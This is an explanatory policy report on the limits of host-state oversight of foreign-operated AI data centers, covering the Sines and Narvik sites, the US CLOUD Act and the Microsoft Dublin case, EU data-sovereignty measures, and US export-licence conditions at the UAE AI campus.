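# Limits on what a host state can see and enforce inside foreign-operated AI data centers

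## Who controls what in a foreign-operated AI data center

An AI data center houses computers with accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic that artificial-intelligence models need. The best-known accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Many countries now host AI data centers for foreign companies, most of them American. The host state is the country where the data center is located. The operator is the company that runs the servers and controls access to them, even if someone else owns the building. The operator's home state is the country where it has its headquarters. Operators rent computing capacity to tenants, which may come from a third country.

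Most of the work in an AI data center is either training or inference. Training produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it again. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference consist of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and laws measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

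Many states host far more inference than training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that training a large system requires chips together in one place. Inference is more spread out because voice assistants and similar services respond faster when the server is near the user, as industry experts told Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of interconnected data centers) worldwide. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had accelerators, and 24 of those countries had equipment suited to training.

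### One building, from the fence to the weights

At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, several companies share one building. Start Campus builds and runs the site. In October 2025, Start Campus announced that Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, had chosen it for about 12,600 Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft uses the capacity to serve its own customers, according to *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (Laxmidas, 2026).

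Start Campus controls the land and the building. An official at the gate can see how large the halls are, who is building them and what the trucks deliver. Much of this is also visible remotely. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) dates the land clearing and the completion of the first building partly from satellite images.

Start Campus is connected to the public electricity grid. For its second building, the company is adding a high-voltage substation and a 400/150 kV substation, as the Portuguese business newspaper ECO reported in *Start Campus avança em fevereiro com segundo edifício do centro de dados* (2026). A meter at the grid connection records how much electricity the whole site draws. A monthly total indicates how hard the machines worked, but not for whom or on what tasks.

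Cooling can be used to check the electricity meter's reading, because servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI estimated from cooling equipment, satellite images and company disclosures that the computers at Sines can draw 33 megawatts. This is close to the company's own figure of 31 megawatts for the first building, but the two figures are not fully independent because Epoch AI relied partly on company disclosures.

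Nscale owns the servers. The model it chose, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a rack, so 12,600 GPUs fill 175 racks, which an inspector could count in a morning. At 130 kilowatts per rack, the minimum Start Campus gives for this deployment, they would draw about 23 megawatts, which fits within the building's 31-megawatt capacity. For most cloud sites, nobody outside the company has such a count. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from the largest cloud providers, and none would or could say how many GPUs were in any region.

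An official who counts the chips in a data center can calculate the maximum computation it could perform, but cannot tell from that whether a particular training run took place. Epoch AI puts the peak at Sines at 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at low (8-bit) precision. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 44 hours at that peak, or about five and a half days at a third of the peak, which is more realistic. In either case, the run could begin and end between two monthly electricity bills.

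An official with the right equipment could measure how much network traffic the fibre cables carry into and out of the building. The official may not be able to read the content, because cloud providers commonly let customers encrypt data both in storage and in transit.

An operator assigns, monitors, updates and shuts off servers through software called the control plane. The people who use it can be in another country. Someone standing in the hall at Sines would see only the equipment and perhaps a technician replacing a part. According to Start Campus's announcement, Nscale deploys the GPUs and Microsoft receives the service, but the announcement does not specify where Nscale's software stops and Microsoft's begins. A regulator would need to know this because an order to cut off a customer has to reach the company that can carry it out.

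Control-plane arrangements vary by contract. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes clouds that Microsoft, Google or Amazon runs itself, with extra controls for the customer, and clouds that a local partner runs. In one Microsoft product, the customer keeps the encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and can withdraw them at any time. This moves some control from the operator to the customer, but the host government gains nothing from it unless it is the customer.

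Even the operator can see only part of its tenants' workloads (the jobs that run on the servers). Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that a provider, using data it already collects, knows who pays, can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, and can estimate how many operations a big job has used. At that time, it could not verify which model a customer was running or what data went into it without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider can also close a customer's account. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep such records and give them to governments on a legal demand, or routinely report very large training runs. The host's best evidence about workloads would then come from the company it is trying to supervise.

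Finally, the company that developed the model, or a customer with its own copy, controls the model weights, which are stored as files. Nothing on the outside of a rack shows whether it holds weights, and encryption can keep them unreadable even to someone who takes the server away.

The chain of companies can be longer than at Sines. At Narvik in northern Norway, a joint venture between Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft manages the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Nscale owns the data center, and Microsoft is to rent more than 30,000 GPUs there from 2027. OpenAI had planned to take capacity directly from Nscale but said in April 2026 that it would go through Microsoft instead, as ITPro reported in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). It did so for financial reasons, since the deal falls under its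 existing contract with Microsoft's cloud, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026). Such a switch changes which company is responsible for the workload without changing the building.

### Two states, one building

Control over a data center involves legal authority, knowledge of what is happening inside, and the ability to change it, though people often treat the three as one. Suppose Portugal required notice before any training run above 10²⁵ operations. It could pass the law with legal authority alone, but to find out that a company had started such a run, it would need information that is mostly in the operator's records. To stop that run without affecting other tenants, it would need access to the data center's control plane. Without that access, it would have to cut the power, which would stop the other tenants' work too.

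International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two that matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. At Sines, Portugal has a territorial claim over everyone in the building, Britain has a nationality claim over Nscale, and the United States has one over Microsoft. All three claims can be valid at the same time, and they can conflict. For example, the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad.

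Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, one that small states have as well as large ones. The companies' conduct suggests that they also take their home state's jurisdiction seriously. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues read the promise as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still reaches those services. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that a claim of jurisdiction becomes control only through enforcement power, company cooperation or agreements between states.

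### How often the operator is foreign

Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how common the overlap is. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. They then consulted the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, used Google and trade databases where Perplexity returned nothing clear, and reviewed each entry by hand. They listed 775 existing and planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the US.

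| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment. Among projects whose sources mention AI, the American share of investment is more than half. The expensive sites are therefore most likely to be subject to US authority as well as the host state's.

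More than half of the projects in the study have no identified operator, partly because some existed only as plans. Counting only investment with a known operator raises the American share to about 75%. Including missing Chinese projects would lower the American share, but China publishes little about its own computing sites. The study's 53% figure for the share of investment operated by foreign companies includes Chinese firms operating in China. Without them, the share is about 49%.

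Investment is also a rough proxy for computing capacity. Construction costs vary by country, large buyers get discounts, and many projects have no public price. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before Nscale's deals at Sines and Narvik. Richardson and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same figures.

The study defines "operator" broadly, as any company that either ran a data center's operations or provided cloud services there. Its list of default operators includes Amazon's cloud business, which runs servers, and Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. A government with a claim on Equinix may be able to influence access to the building and its cooling, but not the servers inside. The 48% is therefore best read as the share of investment over which the US could assert some claim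 through a company. The study was not designed to measure how much the US could learn or change by asserting that claim.

### What the host can do on its own

It is also unclear whether hosting a data center gives a state real insight and control, or only nominal authority.

There is a good case that host states have real power over foreign-operated data centers, starting with the grid connection a data center needs to run. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that Nscale is waiting in the capacity queue of the Norwegian grid operator Statnett, with applications for a gigawatt at one site in Helgeland and 140 megawatts for another. Permits give host authorities similar power. Start Campus, for example, needs a licence from the municipality of Sines for its second building. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other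 serious setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied. The rate was 30% in Malaysia and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were the recurring obstacle. Political and regulatory trouble in the host country was among the most frequent causes overall, alongside shortages of money, energy, staff and chips.

These powers are strongest before the chips arrive, when the company can also still abandon the project. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate project in Britain, citing regulation and energy prices. According to ITPro, Bloomberg reported that Google would rent the capacity, so it may not stay empty. Once a site is running, a threat to cut the power is credible mainly in an emergency, because a cut would affect every tenant at once. It also would not affect model weights that the developer has copied to another country.

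A host state can also compel people to provide information. Norway requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. A host can summon local staff, but what they know depends on their jobs. An employee of the joint venture at Narvik would know the cooling system well but might never have seen a list of Microsoft's customers.

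Portugal has gone much further than issuing a summons. On 7 November 2023, investigators searched government premises and detained five people in an investigation of suspected corruption and influence-peddling around several projects, including the Sines data center. Two were directors of Start Campus, and the company became a formal suspect, according to ECO's *Operação Influencer. António Costa apanhado em falso com escutas telefónicas* (2026). The prime minister resigned, though prosecutors never made him a formal suspect. The five detainees were later released, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Operação Influencer*, and by April 2026 prosecutors had charged nobody. Start Campus finished its first building in the meantime.

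The Operação Influencer inquiry concerns how the project won official favour and began before any of Nscale's chips reached Sines, but it gives some idea of how much access a state gains by seizing equipment. Investigators took about 150 devices. Three years later, they had completed the forensic work on roughly 120, according to SOL's *Operação Influencer faz três anos e há provas que continuam inacessíveis* (2026), but still could not get into the others. Court appeals and a disagreement over access to emails were also slowing the case.

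## The US CLOUD Act and data held by American operators abroad

In a drug case that began in 2013, American investigators sought data held in a foreign country by ordering the operator to retrieve it, without seizing any devices.

### Microsoft's servers in Dublin

In December 2013, federal agents asked a court in New York for a warrant covering a Microsoft customer's e-mail account. As the US Supreme Court recounted in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), a magistrate judge found probable cause to believe that someone was using the account for drug trafficking. Microsoft gave the agents the account information it kept in the United States. It kept the e-mails only in its data center in Dublin, and it asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

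The magistrate judge refused to quash the warrant, and a district judge upheld the refusal. The court then held Microsoft in contempt, on terms the company and the government had agreed. In July 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and the appeal judges concluded that the act's warrant provisions exist to protect users' privacy and that Congress had not meant them to apply abroad.

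The warrant gave Irish courts and police no role, because Microsoft itself would have retrieved the e-mails and brought them to the United States. Ireland, Britain and the European Commission did file briefs at the Supreme Court, all supporting neither side.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never answered the question. On 23 March, Congress enacted the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it, and in April the Court declared the dispute moot.

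### What an American operator must disclose

The CLOUD Act added one sentence to the Stored Communications Act, which requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose data that the older law covers if the data is within the provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. The US Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) places this duty on companies that let users send and receive messages and on those that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A company that rents out accelerators to the public fits the second description.

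Control of the data counts for more than ownership of the building or the servers. At Sines, Microsoft could control its customers' data although it owns neither. A US court also needs jurisdiction over the company. The US Department of Justice noted in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that the Act did not change this requirement, and that it is easiest to meet when the company is in the United States. Microsoft plainly meets it, but a court would have to examine the American ties of Nscale, which is British.

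To read the contents of a customer's communications, American authorities normally get a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a specific crime. The statute still lets them use a subpoena or a lesser court order for contents on rented storage and processing services, if they notify the customer. For other records about a customer, a court order is enough. To get one, the authorities must show reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.

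Basic customer details require even less legal process. An agency with statutory subpoena power can obtain a customer's name, address, session times, types of service, network address and means of payment without going to a judge first, and it does not have to tell the customer. A host regulator trying to find out who was training a large model would first want much the same information.

### The operator's right to challenge an order

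The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to quash or modify a demand on the ground that it conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force with the United States and lets providers bring similar challenges under its own law.

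The judge must then find that disclosure would break that law and that the interests of justice favour the provider. The judge considers, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the information in a less damaging way. Until the judge rules, the provider must preserve the data but usually need not produce it.

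This right covers only the contents of communications. A provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh a foreign state's interests, if the demand is for customer records or the host state has no agreement with the United States. The Act left comity in place for such cases but added no deadline or automatic pause.

An agreement also affects whether the host finds out about a demand. American courts can forbid a provider to disclose that it has received one. If the host has an agreement, the provider may still tell a designated authority there that the US has demanded the contents of a national's or resident's communications. The provider is not required to do so, and the exception does not apply to hosts without an agreement.

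### What American law stops an operator from giving the host

A separate rule, most of which dates from long before 2018, bars providers that serve the public from knowingly divulging the contents of customers' communications to others, including foreign governments, unless an exception applies. A court order from the host state is not an exception. If a Portuguese judge ordered Microsoft to produce a Portuguese suspect's messages about a crime in Portugal, Microsoft could still fear liability at home for obeying. The Department of Justice acknowledged in 2019 that many American providers refuse such orders even when the company's headquarters is the only connection to the United States.

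The host can then ask for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. American officials review the request under American standards and may seek their own court order. The process can take many months.

Executive agreements offer a faster way to obtain data. Each government removes the legal barriers to the other's qualifying orders, and investigators send those orders straight to the company. The US government does not review each order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018). Britain has such an agreement. Canada was still negotiating one when Senator Ron Wyden urged the US in a letter to use the talks to rule out secret surveillance orders to American companies.

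These agreements are much more useful to police than to an AI regulator. Orders must concern serious crime, name specific people or accounts, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. They may not collect data in bulk or target US persons, which the Act defines to include companies incorporated in the United States. A host that suspects an American AI developer of an undeclared training run therefore cannot use an agreement to get the developer's files. An agreement also removes only the American legal obstacle to complying with an order. It does not oblige a company to comply, so the host must enforce the order under its own law.

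The emergency exception has a similar limit. A provider may disclose contents without an order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but only to a "governmental entity", which the statute defines as an American federal, state or local body. A host government would have to get such material through American authorities or find another exception.

The customer's consent is another exception, potentially a useful one for host states. A host could require large tenants to agree in advance that the operator may give specified logs to the host's regulator. A tenant might argue that consent given under such a rule is not "lawful consent", but the host would not need US government permission to try this approach.

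There is also some doubt about whether the ban applies to data stored abroad. The sentence Congress added in 2018 extends the duties to preserve, back up and disclose to such data, but does not mention the ban on divulging. A host could therefore argue that the ban stops at the American border. The Department of Justice itself wrote of "potential restrictions" when describing the companies' worries. An operator headquartered in the United States would take a considerable risk by acting on the host's reading.

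### Weights, training logs and customer records

The ban on disclosure to foreign governments is much narrower for records than for messages. A provider may not volunteer customer records to a "governmental entity", again meaning an American one, but may give them to anyone else. An operator therefore seems free to tell a host who its tenants are and how many chips they use. However, in 2018 Congress added explicit permission to give records to governments with agreements, which would have been unnecessary if all foreign governments could already receive them. The older, broadly worded permission still remains.

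The table applies these rules to what an AI data center holds. The entries for training logs and weights are interpretations of the text, since the Microsoft case concerned only e-mail.

| Data | What US authorities need | Can the operator give it to a host that has no agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' stored messages, including prompts to a chatbot | Normally a warrant | Only with consent or under another exception |
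| Tenant's name, payment details and session times | A subpoena | Yes |
| Operator's own logs of a tenant's jobs and chip use | A court order | Yes |
| Training logs that a tenant writes and stores on rented servers | Probably a warrant | Probably only with the tenant's consent |
| A tenant's model weights | Probably a warrant | Probably only with the tenant's consent |
| Operator's own weights and training logs | An ordinary subpoena or search warrant | Yes, as far as communications law is concerned |

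A tenant's weights probably count as contents, because the ban on disclosure by storage and processing providers also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer transmitted. Training a model on text the tenant has uploaded creates weights in roughly that way. A judge might still find it strained to call several hundred gigabytes of numbers the contents of a communication. In that case the weights might count only as "other information pertaining to" the customer, which American investigators could get with a court order and the operator could give to the host. Much would also depend on the tenant's contract, because the ban applies only if the provider may not use the contents for anything beyond providing storage and processing.

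The last row applies to companies that train their own models in their own data centers, so they have no customer whose records the CLOUD Act could cover. American courts can still order a company in the United States to produce material it controls abroad, which the Department of Justice describes as a long-established principle. The ban does not prevent a host from demanding the company's training logs, because no customer's communications are involved. But the host may have no law that lets it demand the logs, or they may be at headquarters.

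### Two orders for the same logs

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Portugal and rents 8,000 accelerators there to a French AI company. Suppose also that Portugal requires notice of training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Its regulator suspects an unreported run in March and orders the operator to hand over the job logs, which list start times, the number of chips and the user names of the French engineers. It also reminds the operator not to send the logs to a foreign authority unlawfully. In the same week, American prosecutors investigating a software theft obtain a court order for the same logs. Portugal has no executive agreement with the United States.

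The operator first has to establish where the logs came from. If its own software generated them to schedule and bill jobs, they are records about a customer. American communications law does not prevent the operator from disclosing such records to Portugal, so it can give them to the regulator at once. If the French company's engineers wrote the logs and saved them as files, the operator should ask that company for its consent.

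The American order conflicts with European law because the user names are personal data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign order to transfer personal data can be recognized or enforced only if an international agreement supports it, although another lawful ground for transfer may exist. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* reports European Data Protection Board guidance that a foreign authority's demand is not a sufficient ground by itself. If the European subsidiary first passes the logs to its American parent company, that transfer falls outside Article 48, but the subsidiary must still comply with the GDPR's other rules.

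The operator can preserve a copy in Portugal to protect the evidence, then ask the American court to withdraw or narrow the order. The 14-day motion is not available, because Portugal has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and the order concerns records rather than the contents of communications. The operator has to argue that comity weighs against the order or that complying would be an undue burden. Its best argument may be that prosecutors could request the logs from Portugal under a legal assistance treaty. If Portugal agreed, the transfer would have a legal basis and Portugal would know exactly what the Americans had received.

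The operator could also offer the prosecutors a version of the logs without the engineers' names. Job times and chip counts for a corporate account may contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR would not apply to them. But the operator would also need to check the EU's Data Act, which has a comparable rule for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. The names may also be what the prosecutors want most from the logs.

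If the judge insists on full disclosure and no European ground for transfer applies, the operator has to break either US or EU law. It can be held in contempt if it defies the court, as Microsoft was, or fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR if it complies. The Department of Justice concedes that such conflicts can force companies to choose which law to follow.

Portugal can read the March logs whether or not the operator obeys an American order to disclose them, but it cannot ensure that no other government reads them. If the order is secret and the operator obeys it, Portugal may never learn that another government has read the logs.

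But if the regulator demanded message contents, such as the prompts users had sent to the French company's model, the operator could cite American law and refuse, unless it had consent or another exception applied. Portugal could fine the operator or summon its local managers, which might persuade it to comply or to leave, but the regulator would not have the prompts in the meantime.

### What American companies can promise

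In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

No company subject to the jurisdiction of American courts could honestly have given the guarantee. His second statement is harder to assess, because a host state cannot independently count disclosures that a court has ordered a company to keep secret.

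In 2026 Computer Weekly asked Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle how they would technically prevent a court order from reaching customer data, how they could process readable data without having the keys, and whether software updates written in the United States could get around local controls. According to its article *Cloud and data sovereignty caught in a paradox*, the replies mostly avoided the central issues. When asked about ordinary cloud services, the companies described special products that run disconnected from the provider's network. When asked about updates, they talked about local staff. They also pointed to encryption with keys that the customer holds, but did not address the fact that servers mostly process data unencrypted.

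Computer Weekly concluded that these companies' clouds are incompatible with data sovereignty. It identifies a real weakness, because whoever writes a server's updates can in principle change what the server does. But its most alarming scenario, an update that secretly extracts data on a court's orders, is technically and legally possible but has not been documented. That scenario also depends largely on another American law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel providers to give "technical assistance" in surveillance of foreigners. A company that satisfies every safeguard in the CLOUD Act could still receive a demand under section 702.

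Customer-held keys help when an operator only stores the data, because without the key it can comply with a warrant only by handing over unreadable files. The operator would still know the customer's name, bill and hours of use.

### Europe's answer: change the operator

France has tried to deal with the problem by restricting which companies can get SecNumCloud, a government certificate for cloud services that handle sensitive data. The current rules require a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and cap non-EU shareholdings at 24% for any one company and 39% in total. *Rubio weist US-Diplomaten zur Verteidigung von Datengesetz an* (Satter, 2026) reports French officials as saying that the certificate should guarantee that nobody can seize European cloud data outside a European legal framework.

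The ownership limits address the "possession, custody, or control" test. If a French company runs the servers and holds the keys, an American software supplier served with a warrant has little to hand over. This protection depends on the supplier really having no access to the data, and remote maintenance access could weaken it. A French company that does business in the United States could also face an American court.

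The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would apply similar thinking across the EU. Public authorities would choose among four levels of assurance according to the risk. Biometric Update describes requirements that start with processing and storage in Europe, then move on to safeguards against foreign influence, European ownership, and greater control over the software supply chain. Storage in Europe does little against an American warrant, as the Dublin case showed. The higher levels have more effect because they change who is able to comply with a warrant. The proposal does not exclude American companies altogether, and some providers from outside the EU could gain recognition.

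The Netherlands applied this reasoning when it blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch company that supports the infrastructure for DigiD, the national login for government services. It confirmed the decision in October 2026. No public evidence shows that American authorities had sought DigiD data. The government blocked the sale while it still could, because of what those authorities could demand afterward.

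None of these measures gives a host government more information about what the servers are doing. A European operator may be just as reluctant as an American one to hand over tenant records. But with these measures in place, a regulator who demands those records is more likely to be dealing with a company that answers only to European courts.

### Washington's case and its critics

On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act. According to Satter's Reuters report, Rubio wrote that governments increasingly cite the Act to justify rules that disadvantage or exclude American technology companies. He named SecNumCloud and the EU proposal, and pointed to debates in Malaysia as a sign that the concern was spreading beyond Europe. Diplomats were to raise the subject with their counterparts by 19 December. It was at least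 his fourth such instruction in a year on behalf of large American technology companies. An earlier one concerned data-sovereignty laws and, according to Reuters' *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), also promoted an international forum on cross-border privacy rules.

In the cable, Rubio told diplomats to stress that the Justice Department supervises requests and that courts can review them. They were to contrast this with China, where, he wrote, companies must hand over data without any effective right of appeal. The Justice Department makes the legal case at greater length in its 2019 paper, arguing that the Act gave investigators no new powers and only restored an understanding of the law that the Second Circuit had rejected. More than 60 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each of them to have the power to order people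 in its territory to produce data they possess or control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists France, Ireland, Norway and Portugal among the countries that claim such authority.

The US government is largely right about the law, though its claim of "no new powers" is somewhat overstated. The Act restored access that the Second Circuit's ruling had blocked for the providers it covered. The law firm CMS, in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, describes the Act as extending existing powers to data under a provider's control. The argument about judicial oversight also has gaps, because investigators can get basic customer details with a subpoena, and the judge who reviews a warrant is American and applies American law.

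The critics' better reply is that similar laws produce very different results when one country has most of the large operators. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies run far more of the computing investment they counted outside the United States than domestic companies do. France can order a French cloud company to fetch data from Virginia, but American customers have little reason to keep their data with one. Hosts are also at a disadvantage because an order under the Budapest rule reaches only what a person in the host's territory possesses or controls. If the logs and keys are at an American headquarters, a local subsidiary can truthfully answer that it has neither.

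Politics makes the imbalance more worrying to Europeans. Satter links the concern to President Trump's threats of tariffs, sanctions and even the seizure of allies' territory. Mathilde Velliet, a geopolitics researcher cited by the Hindustan Times, expects the lobbying to add to the unease because it strengthens the impression that the technology companies and the administration are close.

Washington can fairly answer that the agreements mostly benefit other governments. The Justice Department expected this in 2019, since the United States was receiving many more requests for data than it sent. Goodlatte and Nojeim (2025), in *Leverage the CLOUD Act To Protect Encryption*, criticize the agreement with Britain from the opposite direction, because it lets British authorities obtain data from American companies without an American warrant. After Britain ordered Apple to weaken the encryption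 of its cloud backups, Nojeim and Bob Goodlatte, who helped write the Act, called on the Justice Department to withdraw from the agreement. A host that relies on an agreement for access to messages can therefore lose that access in a dispute over something else. The attorney general must also decide every five years whether to renew the finding that the partner meets the Act's conditions.

### Whether the Act narrows the host's view

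If Congress repealed the CLOUD Act, it would again be unclear whether American warrants reach data held abroad, and courts might disagree as they did before 2018. Host governments would gain some protection from American access but no access of their own. The ban on giving them customers' messages is older than the Act and would remain, but the exception for governments with agreements would disappear, so Britain, which has one, would see less than it does now.

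The Act therefore mainly gives a second government access to the data, or confirms access that government already claimed. The restriction on the host state comes from the older ban, which most affects police who need the contents of messages. The ban could also prevent the host's AI regulator from obtaining a tenant's training logs and weights, if courts treat those files as contents and the tenant refuses consent.

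American communications law is a much smaller obstacle to obtaining the records that would first reveal a large training run. If Norway added each tenant's name and monthly chip-hours to what data center operators there must already report, an American operator could lobby against the rule but would struggle to show that the Stored Communications Act prevented it from complying.

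## US export-licence conditions at the UAE AI campus

The CLOUD Act gives the United States legal power over a foreign data center through the company that runs it. The United States also has power through the data center's chips, because American export law still applies to advanced accelerator chips after they leave the country. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to ship these chips to some destinations. BIS can attach licence conditions, which are duties the company accepts in exchange for the chips. These conditions can cover who enters, uses and inspects the data center.

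BIS approved chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on these terms in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 it stopped requiring individual licences for a list of approved firms.

### From one facility to a five-gigawatt campus

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. A committee of the US House of Representatives had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 said it would remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and it sold its Chinese investments. A fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took over those investments, according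 to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Scoop*.

Microsoft and G42 also signed a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Both governments advised on it, but only the two companies are parties. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards in physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

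In September 2024 BIS licensed exports of AI chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. The public account of the licence's terms comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in export law, which includes China). Microsoft also had to keep out anyone on the Entity List, BIS's register of restricted organizations and people. They said nobody could use the facility to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Under the Biden administration's licences, Microsoft built up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

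In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there. UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the campus as "built and operated with leading US technology companies and G42". Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the deal allowed imports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42. Other operators, presumably the American ones, would then run most of the computing. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. These descriptions do not show which company runs the control plane in each building.

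In September 2025, BIS gave Microsoft new licences for GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Two months later, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 GB300s are enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts. At the same ratio, Stargate UAE would need about 350,000.

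The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still discussing those requirements with G42 and Humain on the day of the announcement. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed the first delivery in May 2026. Only that first batch had reached G42 when the rules changed again in July.

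### What a company accepts with the chips

Microsoft's licences, the requirements for G42 and the assurance agreement are unpublished. The best public example of such duties is a rule on validated data centers that BIS issued in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Under the rule, BIS vets a data center operator once, and exporters can then ship chips to its approved sites without a separate licence each time.

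When it applies, the operator must list its current and potential customers, describe its guards, network and staff access rules, and explain how it will log activity and how much computing each use will need. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a promise to comply and to admit American officials for on-site reviews. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments considers the application, and BIS sends successful applicants a letter with conditions fitted to the site's risks. The conditions may include keeping out people who work for particular countries or denying them computing power above a set amount.

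After approval, the operator reports to BIS every six months. Each report covers, as appropriate, the chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how the operator is using its computing power, and a list of customers and what each one uses that computing power for. American officials can check the underlying records on site. BIS can suspend or revoke the approval.

The rule does not require the operator to send these reports to the host government. However, the committee considers the host's assurances to Washington about safe and secure use of the chips when it decides on the application, so the host could ask for something in return, such as copies of the reports.

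BIS made the duties much more detailed in January 2025 in the broader AI Diffusion Rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the guidelines. Data centers must have no windows in their server areas, and must have either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An assessor accredited under a US government programme must certify their security each year. Operators must keep their records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of their facilities.

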